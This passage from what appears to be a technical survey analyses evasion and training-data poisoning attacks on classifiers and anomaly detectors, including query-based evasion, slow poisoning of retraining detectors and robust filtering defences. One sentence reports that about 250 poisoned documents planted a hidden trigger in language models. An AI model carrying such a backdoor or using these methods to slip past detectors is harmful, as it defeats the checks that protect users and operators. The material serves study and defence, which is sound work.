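A linear classifier explains the pattern. An ℓ∞ attack moves the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the features it can change, and a random tenth of the features has, on average, a tenth of the total over all features. An ℓ2 attack moves the score by $\epsilon$ times the length of the vector of those weights, which for a random tenth of the features is about $\sqrt{1/10}$ of the full length.

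Success rates dropped significantly only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. This fits the table if the budgets were so much larger than an unrestricted attack needed that a tenth of the budget was often enough. The rates also count images that the network misclassified without an attack, about 27% of the ImageNet photographs.

The formula implies that the size of the subspace doesn't matter for ℓ1 attacks, which was roughly true for large subspaces but not for small ones. An ℓ1 attacker wants the feature with the largest weight, and a large random set probably includes one with a weight almost as large. Godfrey and colleagues also suspected that their ℓ1 attack sometimes failed to find the best changes.

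These results suggest that an attacker doesn't need one special direction. But they don't show whether unused directions are the cause, since a random subspace of image space lies almost entirely outside the directions in which real images vary.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

The attacks on neural networks described so far use the gradient. An attacker who sees only whether each input passes the classifier has to search for a good direction, which takes longer in more dimensions. Nelson studied how many queries it takes to find an evasion whose cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the minimum.

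His results cover classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both regions are convex. PAYL accepts every packet within a certain weighted ℓ1 distance of the average, so its accepted region is convex.

Suppose the flagged region is convex and the attacker measures the size of a change by its ℓ1 norm. To test whether any change of size $C$ can evade detection, the attacker raises and lowers each of the $D$ features by $C$, one at a time, which takes $2D$ queries. If all of these inputs are flagged, convexity means that every change of size $C$ or less is flagged too, and the attacker tries a larger $C$. If one passes, the smallest change that evades detection has size at most $C$, and the attacker tries a smaller $C$. With 1,000 features,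 and a minimum size known only to lie between 1 and 1,000, seven rounds narrow it to within 10%, using at most 14,000 queries.

The same method works badly for ℓ2 cost. If all $2D$ inputs are flagged, the attacker can rule out only ℓ2 changes smaller than $C/\sqrt{D}$, because a change spread over many features might still pass. No other method solves this in general. Suppose one classifier flags every point in a ball of radius $C$, and another flags only the smallest convex region containing the queries that fall inside that ball. Both classifiers give the same answer to every query, but the second may let a much smaller change pass in a gap between the queries. Ruling out evasions at distance $C/2$ takes more than a million queries with 100 features and more than two trillion with 200.

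| Cost | Flagged region is convex | Accepted region is convex |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| ℓ2 | Exponential | Polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | Exponential | Polynomial |

When the accepted region is convex, the attacker starts from an accepted input and uses random walks to test whether any change within a given cost would be accepted. This takes a polynomial number of queries.

The exponential results apply to the hardest classifiers in the family and to an attacker who accepts only a nearly optimal evasion. A real attacker may face an easier classifier or settle for an evasion that is further from optimal.

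#### Estimating the direction

If the boundary near an input is almost flat, an attacker can estimate the best direction much more cheaply. Starting from a point on the boundary, the attacker tries many small random steps, reverses the ones that were flagged, and averages them all. After $B$ queries, following this average from the original input requires about

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi D}{2B}}$$

times the smallest possible ℓ2 change.

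| Queries | 100 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The number of queries an attacker needs for a given result grows in proportion to the number of features. If the classifier also returns its scores, the attacker can measure their slope directly with about one query per feature.

Searching a random subspace doesn't make a good direction easier to find. With 10,000 features and 100 queries, an attacker who searches only 100 random dimensions finds a direction that requires 16 times the smallest possible change, compared with 12.6 times for a search of the whole space. The attacker estimates the slope more accurately within the subspace, but the subspace contains too little of it. If the attacker could choose 100 dimensions that accounted for half of the squared slope, the same 100 queries would reduce the multiple to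 2.3.

#### Borrowing the direction from a substitute

An attacker can choose a direction without querying the target by computing the gradient of a substitute classifier. Suppose this gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the target's. If the target's boundary is flat, crossing it in this direction requires four times the smallest possible ℓ2 change. With 10,000 features, an attacker would need about 1,000 queries to find an equally good direction by random steps.

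The attacker can also skip the search and send an input that the substitute already misclassifies. Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer rates of 5% for uncorrelated inputs and 98% for correlated ones. If attempts succeeded independently, the attacker would need an average of 20 attempts with uncorrelated inputs and about one with correlated inputs.

Transfer also depends on where the weakness comes from. Leftover starting weights are random, so an attacker can't find them by training a substitute from a different random start. The offsets in Haldar and colleagues' model are in the data, so two networks trained on the same clusters can learn the same weakness. Leftover weights alone therefore can't explain why so many attacks transfer.

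A search can take fewer queries than there are features. Even the most thorough search by Lowd and Meek's spammers took less than a quarter as many queries as there were features.

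## Whether more dimensions make poisoning easier

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can create a weakness in the classifier instead of searching for one after training. Many detectors retrain on data that nobody has checked, so an attacker may be able to poison them just by sending email or network traffic.

Nelson poisoned SpamBayes with messages that could each contain a whole dictionary, in one version about 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. But a defender can easily block a message of 90,000 different words. The number of dimensions matters more when the attacker has to avoid standing out.

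### A small shift in every feature

Suppose a detector learns the average legitimate input from $d$ independent features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. An attacker controls a share $\epsilon$ of the training data and sets every feature of every poisoned example to 1 above its true mean. The average of each feature then rises by $\epsilon$, and the total ℓ2 shift is

$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \dots + \epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{d} .$$

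With 10,000 features and 1% of the data, this is 1.0.

The poisoned examples pass two obvious checks. Each of their features is only one standard deviation from its mean, and about a third of legitimate values are at least that far out. Each poisoned example is $\sqrt{d} = 100$ from the mean overall, but *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) points out that a typical legitimate example is too. A defender who discarded everything that far away would lose much of the legitimate data.

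| Features | Shift in each feature (ℓ∞) | Total ℓ2 shift | Total ℓ1 shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |

Extra dimensions increase the total shift but leave the shift per feature unchanged.

The harm from the total shift depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose the detector assigns each input to the nearer of two class means, which are 4 apart. Without poisoning, it misses 2.3% of malicious inputs. If poisoned examples move the legitimate mean by 1.0 towards the malicious one, the boundary moves by 0.5 and the detector misses 6.7%. With 100 features, the mean moves by 0.1 and the detector misses 2.6%.

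This comparison keeps the class means 4 apart, so each feature separates the classes by 0.4 when there are 100 features and by only 0.04 when there are 10,000. If all 10,000 separated them by 0.4, the means would be 40 apart and a shift of 1.0 would hardly matter. More features help this attacker when each one carries little information about the class.

### Filtering along directions of high variance

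The poisoned examples look ordinary one at a time, but they all lie in the same direction from the mean. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data moves the mean by $\delta$ in some direction, those examples must be about $\delta/\epsilon$ away in that direction on average. They therefore add roughly

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon}$$

to the variance. With $\delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ this is 100, in a direction where legitimate data have a variance of 1.

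Diakonikolas and Kane describe a filter that uses this:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is not much larger than legitimate data would have, return the mean of the data.
3. Otherwise, remove examples that are further out in this direction than legitimate data should be, and go back to step 1.

The filter doesn't have to find every poisoned example, since those that lie in random directions mostly cancel out. It also removes some legitimate examples, but its designers choose the cut-off so that it removes more poisoned examples than legitimate ones.

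The table compares the worst-case errors of several ways to estimate the mean, leaving out constant factors. The Tukey median combines the medians in every possible direction.

| Method | Error | With $d=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | No limit | No limit |
| Remove distant examples, then average | $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ | 1.0 |
| Median of each feature | $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ | 1.0 |
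| Tukey median | $\epsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Filter | $\epsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\epsilon)}$ | 0.02 |

No method can do better than an error proportional to $\epsilon$, however much data it has, because an attacker can make two distributions whose means differ by about $\epsilon$ look identical. The Tukey median achieves this error for normally distributed data, but computing the median is NP-hard in general.

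Efficient methods first appeared in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, removed the error's dependence on dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently reduced that dependence to a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$, which is about 3 for 10,000 features.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a direct implementation of the first version of the filter often removed nothing, so they tuned its cut-off to the data. They tested it on artificial data with 100 to 400 features, 1,000 examples per feature and 10% noise. The error of the ordinary mean grew with dimension, even when distant points were removed first. The filter was almost as accurate as averaging only the clean examples.

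They also added noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The original data resemble a map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions. The noise ruined the map and the filter mostly restored it, but the filter also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey. A filter for security data could similarly discard a rare kind of legitimate software.

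### What the guarantee requires

The error of 0.02 requires about $d/\epsilon^2$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 features and 1% poisoning, that is 100 million. With fewer examples, ordinary sampling error takes over. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) gives the combined error from $n$ examples as about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \epsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\epsilon)} .$$

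With 100,000 examples, the first term is 0.32, about fifteen times the second. Having more dimensions still hurts the defender here, but it would do so even without an attacker.

The guarantee also assumes that legitimate data have a variance of 1 in every direction and few extreme values. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error rises to about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The defender then needs about $d/\epsilon$ examples, or a million in the same case.

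Redundant features can make this weaker guarantee useless. If every pair of features has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance in the direction where they all rise together is

$$1 + (d-1)\rho .$$

With 10,000 features and a correlation of just 0.01, this is 101. The legitimate data alone then vary as much in that direction as the poisoned examples made the data vary before, so the attack no longer stands out. The guaranteed error is $\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{0.01}$, or about 1.0, the same as without the filter, because $\sigma$ now grows with the dimension.

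A defender who knows how features correlate in clean data can rescale the data so that every direction has a variance of 1, and then filter it. But for normally distributed data, Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2017 method for learning those correlations from poisoned examples needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ examples, which is a trillion here. Using fewer features or a trusted set of clean data would make the correlations much easier to learn.

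All these formulas measure the attacker's effort as a share of the training data, so adding clean data weakens an attacker who has a fixed number of poisoned examples. More clean data doesn't weaken every attack, however. Souly and others reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Their finding is about the size of the model and its training set, not the number of features.

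### Moving the centre of normal traffic

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that flags any input farther than $r$ from the mean of its training data. The detector adds each input it accepts to that data. An attacker can therefore send a series of inputs at the edge of the accepted region, each pulling the mean a little closer to an attack that the detector would otherwise flag.

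If the detector starts with $n$ examples and never discards any data, then $i$ attack inputs move the mean by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. If it gives every new input a fixed weight of $1/n$, so that old data gradually lose influence, the same inputs move the mean by $i/n$ radii. The table shows how many inputs the attacker needs when $n$ is 1,000.

| Distance to move the mean | Detector keeps everything | Old data fade |
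|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A detector that keeps everything is much harder to poison, but it also adapts very slowly when legitimate traffic changes.

Neither formula contains the number of features, $d$, because both measure the shift in units of the detector's radius. With independent features, the radius has to grow as $\sqrt{d}$ for the detector to accept ordinary inputs, so the ℓ2 shift grows too.

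For one update rule, the shift depends on dimension even when measured in radii. Under this rule, each new input replaces its nearest neighbour in the training data, which should keep the data varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker repeatedly taking the best single step against it, with 100 training points and between 2 and 100 features. The mean moved at a steady rate, which rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of features. With many features, the rule was less secure than letting old data fade. In high dimensions, the region closer to one training point than to any other is larger, so an attacker can replace that point with one much further in the direction of the attack. Once there were more features than training points, adding features no longer helped the attacker.

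These results let the attacker send all the traffic. If the attacker sends only a share $\epsilon$ of it and old data fade, the expected shift never exceeds

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

radii, however long the attack lasts. For 1% of the traffic and a radius of 100, this is 1.01, almost exactly the $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ of the first example. An attack that starts 1.5 radii from the mean needs a shift of 0.5, so the attacker would have to send a third of all traffic. This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting all legitimate inputs while its centre moves. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a detector that stops learning when false alarms become too frequent, and found that this restricts the attacker considerably as well.

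### Poisoning the correlations

Some detectors learn how features vary together, and an attacker can poison this learning too. Nelson's dissertation describes one such attack, which Rubinstein and others published in 2009. The target was a detector for Abilene, a backbone network that linked 12 sites in the United States and so carried 144 flows from one site to another. The detector measured the traffic on each link, and these measurements were redundant because a single flow could pass over several links. It applied principal component analysis to the measurements, treated the main directions of variation as normal, and flagged traffic that departed from them.

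Suppose normal traffic has a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the detector treats only the direction with the highest variance as normal. If an attacker adds useless traffic that raises the second variance to 6, the detector treats the second direction as normal instead and ignores a later attack along it. The attacker only has to create variance, because this detector treats high variance as normal, unlike the filter for poisoned data, which treats unusually high variance as suspicious.

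The defence, ANTIDOTE, finds the main directions using a measure of spread that is less affected by extreme values, and it sets its alarm threshold differently. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE and the original detector performed similarly. When the attacker added 10% extra traffic, the original detector became much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse.

Nelson also simulated an attacker who adds a little more useless traffic each week while the detector retrains. When the amount grew by 5% or 15% a week, the original detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

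The same patience works against a check on two redundant features. Suppose each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.2. A detector flags any input whose difference is more than three standard deviations from zero, which is 1.34, and retrains each week on what it accepted. The attacker supplies a share $\epsilon$ of the accepted inputs and places them right at the threshold $t$, half on each side. Next week's threshold is then given by

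$$t_{\text{new}}^2 = 9\left[\,0.2\,(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,t^2\right] .$$

An attacker who controls 10% of the data can gradually raise the threshold from 1.34 to about 4, and one who controls more than a ninth can raise it without limit. A hard rule, such as the one for a connection's total bytes, doesn't weaken like this, however many connections an attacker sends.

### Poisoning feature selection

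Poisoned data can also change which features a classifier uses. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked Lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, each used to detect malicious PDFs. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the elastic net combines this penalty with Lasso's.

The detector started with 114 keyword counts and 300 training files. The simulated attacker added up to 75 files, or 20% of the final training data, and adjusted their keyword counts to maximize the retrained detector's error. Averaged over five runs, Lasso's error rate on 5,000 other files rose from 2% to 20%, and the other two did slightly better. Adding copies of real files with the wrong label did much less damage. An attacker with only similar data did about as well as one with the actual training files. *A Separation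 Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats attackers who can and can't see the training data as separate threats to feature selection, so this result may not carry over to other settings.

To measure how much the selection changed, Xiao and colleagues compared the $k$ features with the largest weights before and after the attack. If the two sets share $r$ of $d$ features, their similarity is

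$$\frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)} ,$$

which is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Two random sets of 30 out of 114 keywords share about 8. Fewer than 5% poisoned files, or about 15, brought Lasso's similarity close to 0.

A low similarity can exaggerate the harm when features are redundant. If poisoning makes a spam filter select "winner" instead of "lottery", the filter may work just as well. The change could still help an attacker who plans to evade the filter later. Xiao and colleagues describe poisoning that keeps a spammer's favourite words out of the selected set, or gets easily changed features into it, but in their experiment they only tried to raise the error rate.

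Ridge regression's feature selection held up best against poisoning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression spreads weight more evenly over more features, so each training file has less influence. Spreading weight also helped against evasion attacks that change a few features. But the training set had fewer than three files per feature, and Xiao and colleagues left the effect of that ratio to future work.

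### Why some datasets resist poisoning

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage any attack could do to a linear SVM trained on filtered data. Their filter keeps an example only if it is within a certain distance of its class mean and not too far from that mean along the line joining the two class means. In their first experiments, the filter used the true means, which a real defender wouldn't know.

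The table shows how well the classifier performed against the strongest attack found. The amount of poison is measured relative to the amount of clean data. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, represented by the outputs of a neural network, and IMDB contains film reviews, represented by the words in them.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with poison |
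|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ones and sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | At most 4% (30% poison) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | At most 4% (30% poison) |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 23% (3% poison) |

They also calculated that no attack that passes the filter could push the error above about 7% on one image dataset or about 10% on the other. These limits assume that the filter does little harm to the clean data and that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data.

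Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's weakness to its many irrelevant words. Every such word adds to the distance between an ordinary review and the mean of its class without moving the classes further apart, so the first test has to allow larger distances. The second test covers only one direction, so an attacker can place poisoned points at the full allowed distance in the others. But a large number of features isn't a weakness by itself, since Dogfish has more features than training examples and still resisted poisoning.

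Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose an SVM trained on clean data has weights $w$ and an average loss of $L$. If $S$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $w \cdot x$ that a poisoned example can have, the error rate after poisoning is at most

$$L + \epsilon\,(1+S) .$$

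When every feature can range from 0 to 1, $S$ is the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$. The formula for ℓ∞ evasion divides the score by this same sum. Many weak features can together make it large, which leaves the classifier more open to both evasion and poisoning. With 3% poison, the second term is 0.18 if $S$ is 5. If $S$ is 100, the term is 3.03 and the formula gives no guarantee.

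The formula gives an upper bound on the damage but doesn't predict how large it will be. Lasso keeps $\lVert w\rVert_1$ small, yet it did slightly worse than ridge regression in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

Suya and colleagues then ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs without a filter, with 3% poison. For each dataset, they measured the separation between the class means along $w$ and divided it by the spread within the classes and by $S$. The Adult dataset contains census records, and Enron contains emails.

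| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The three pairs of digits all have 784 features, but poisoning did nearly three times as much damage to the fours and nines as to the ones and sevens. The number of features can't explain that difference, but the separation between the classes might. Accuracy on clean data is also a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier is to poisoning. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, which lowered the clean error to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it by 33 points. They acknowledge that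 correlations across a few datasets don't establish the cause.

Filtering the Enron emails with Steinhardt and colleagues' two tests raised separation ÷ $S$ from 0.01 to 0.11, which is higher than for Dogfish. Poisoning still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The filter left separation ÷ spread at 1.18, so restricting the points an attacker can add may help little when the features barely separate the classes.

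A real filter also has to estimate the class means from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested such a filter, ones and sevens remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on ones and sevens and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The poisoned examples had moved the estimated means and rotated the line between them, so the filter accepted points far outside the original limits.

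The defender could estimate the means with a robust method instead, but 30% poisoning may be too much for a robust method as well. If the attacker gives all the poisoned digits the same label, they make up about 38% of that class, and the guarantee in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* holds only up to 28%.
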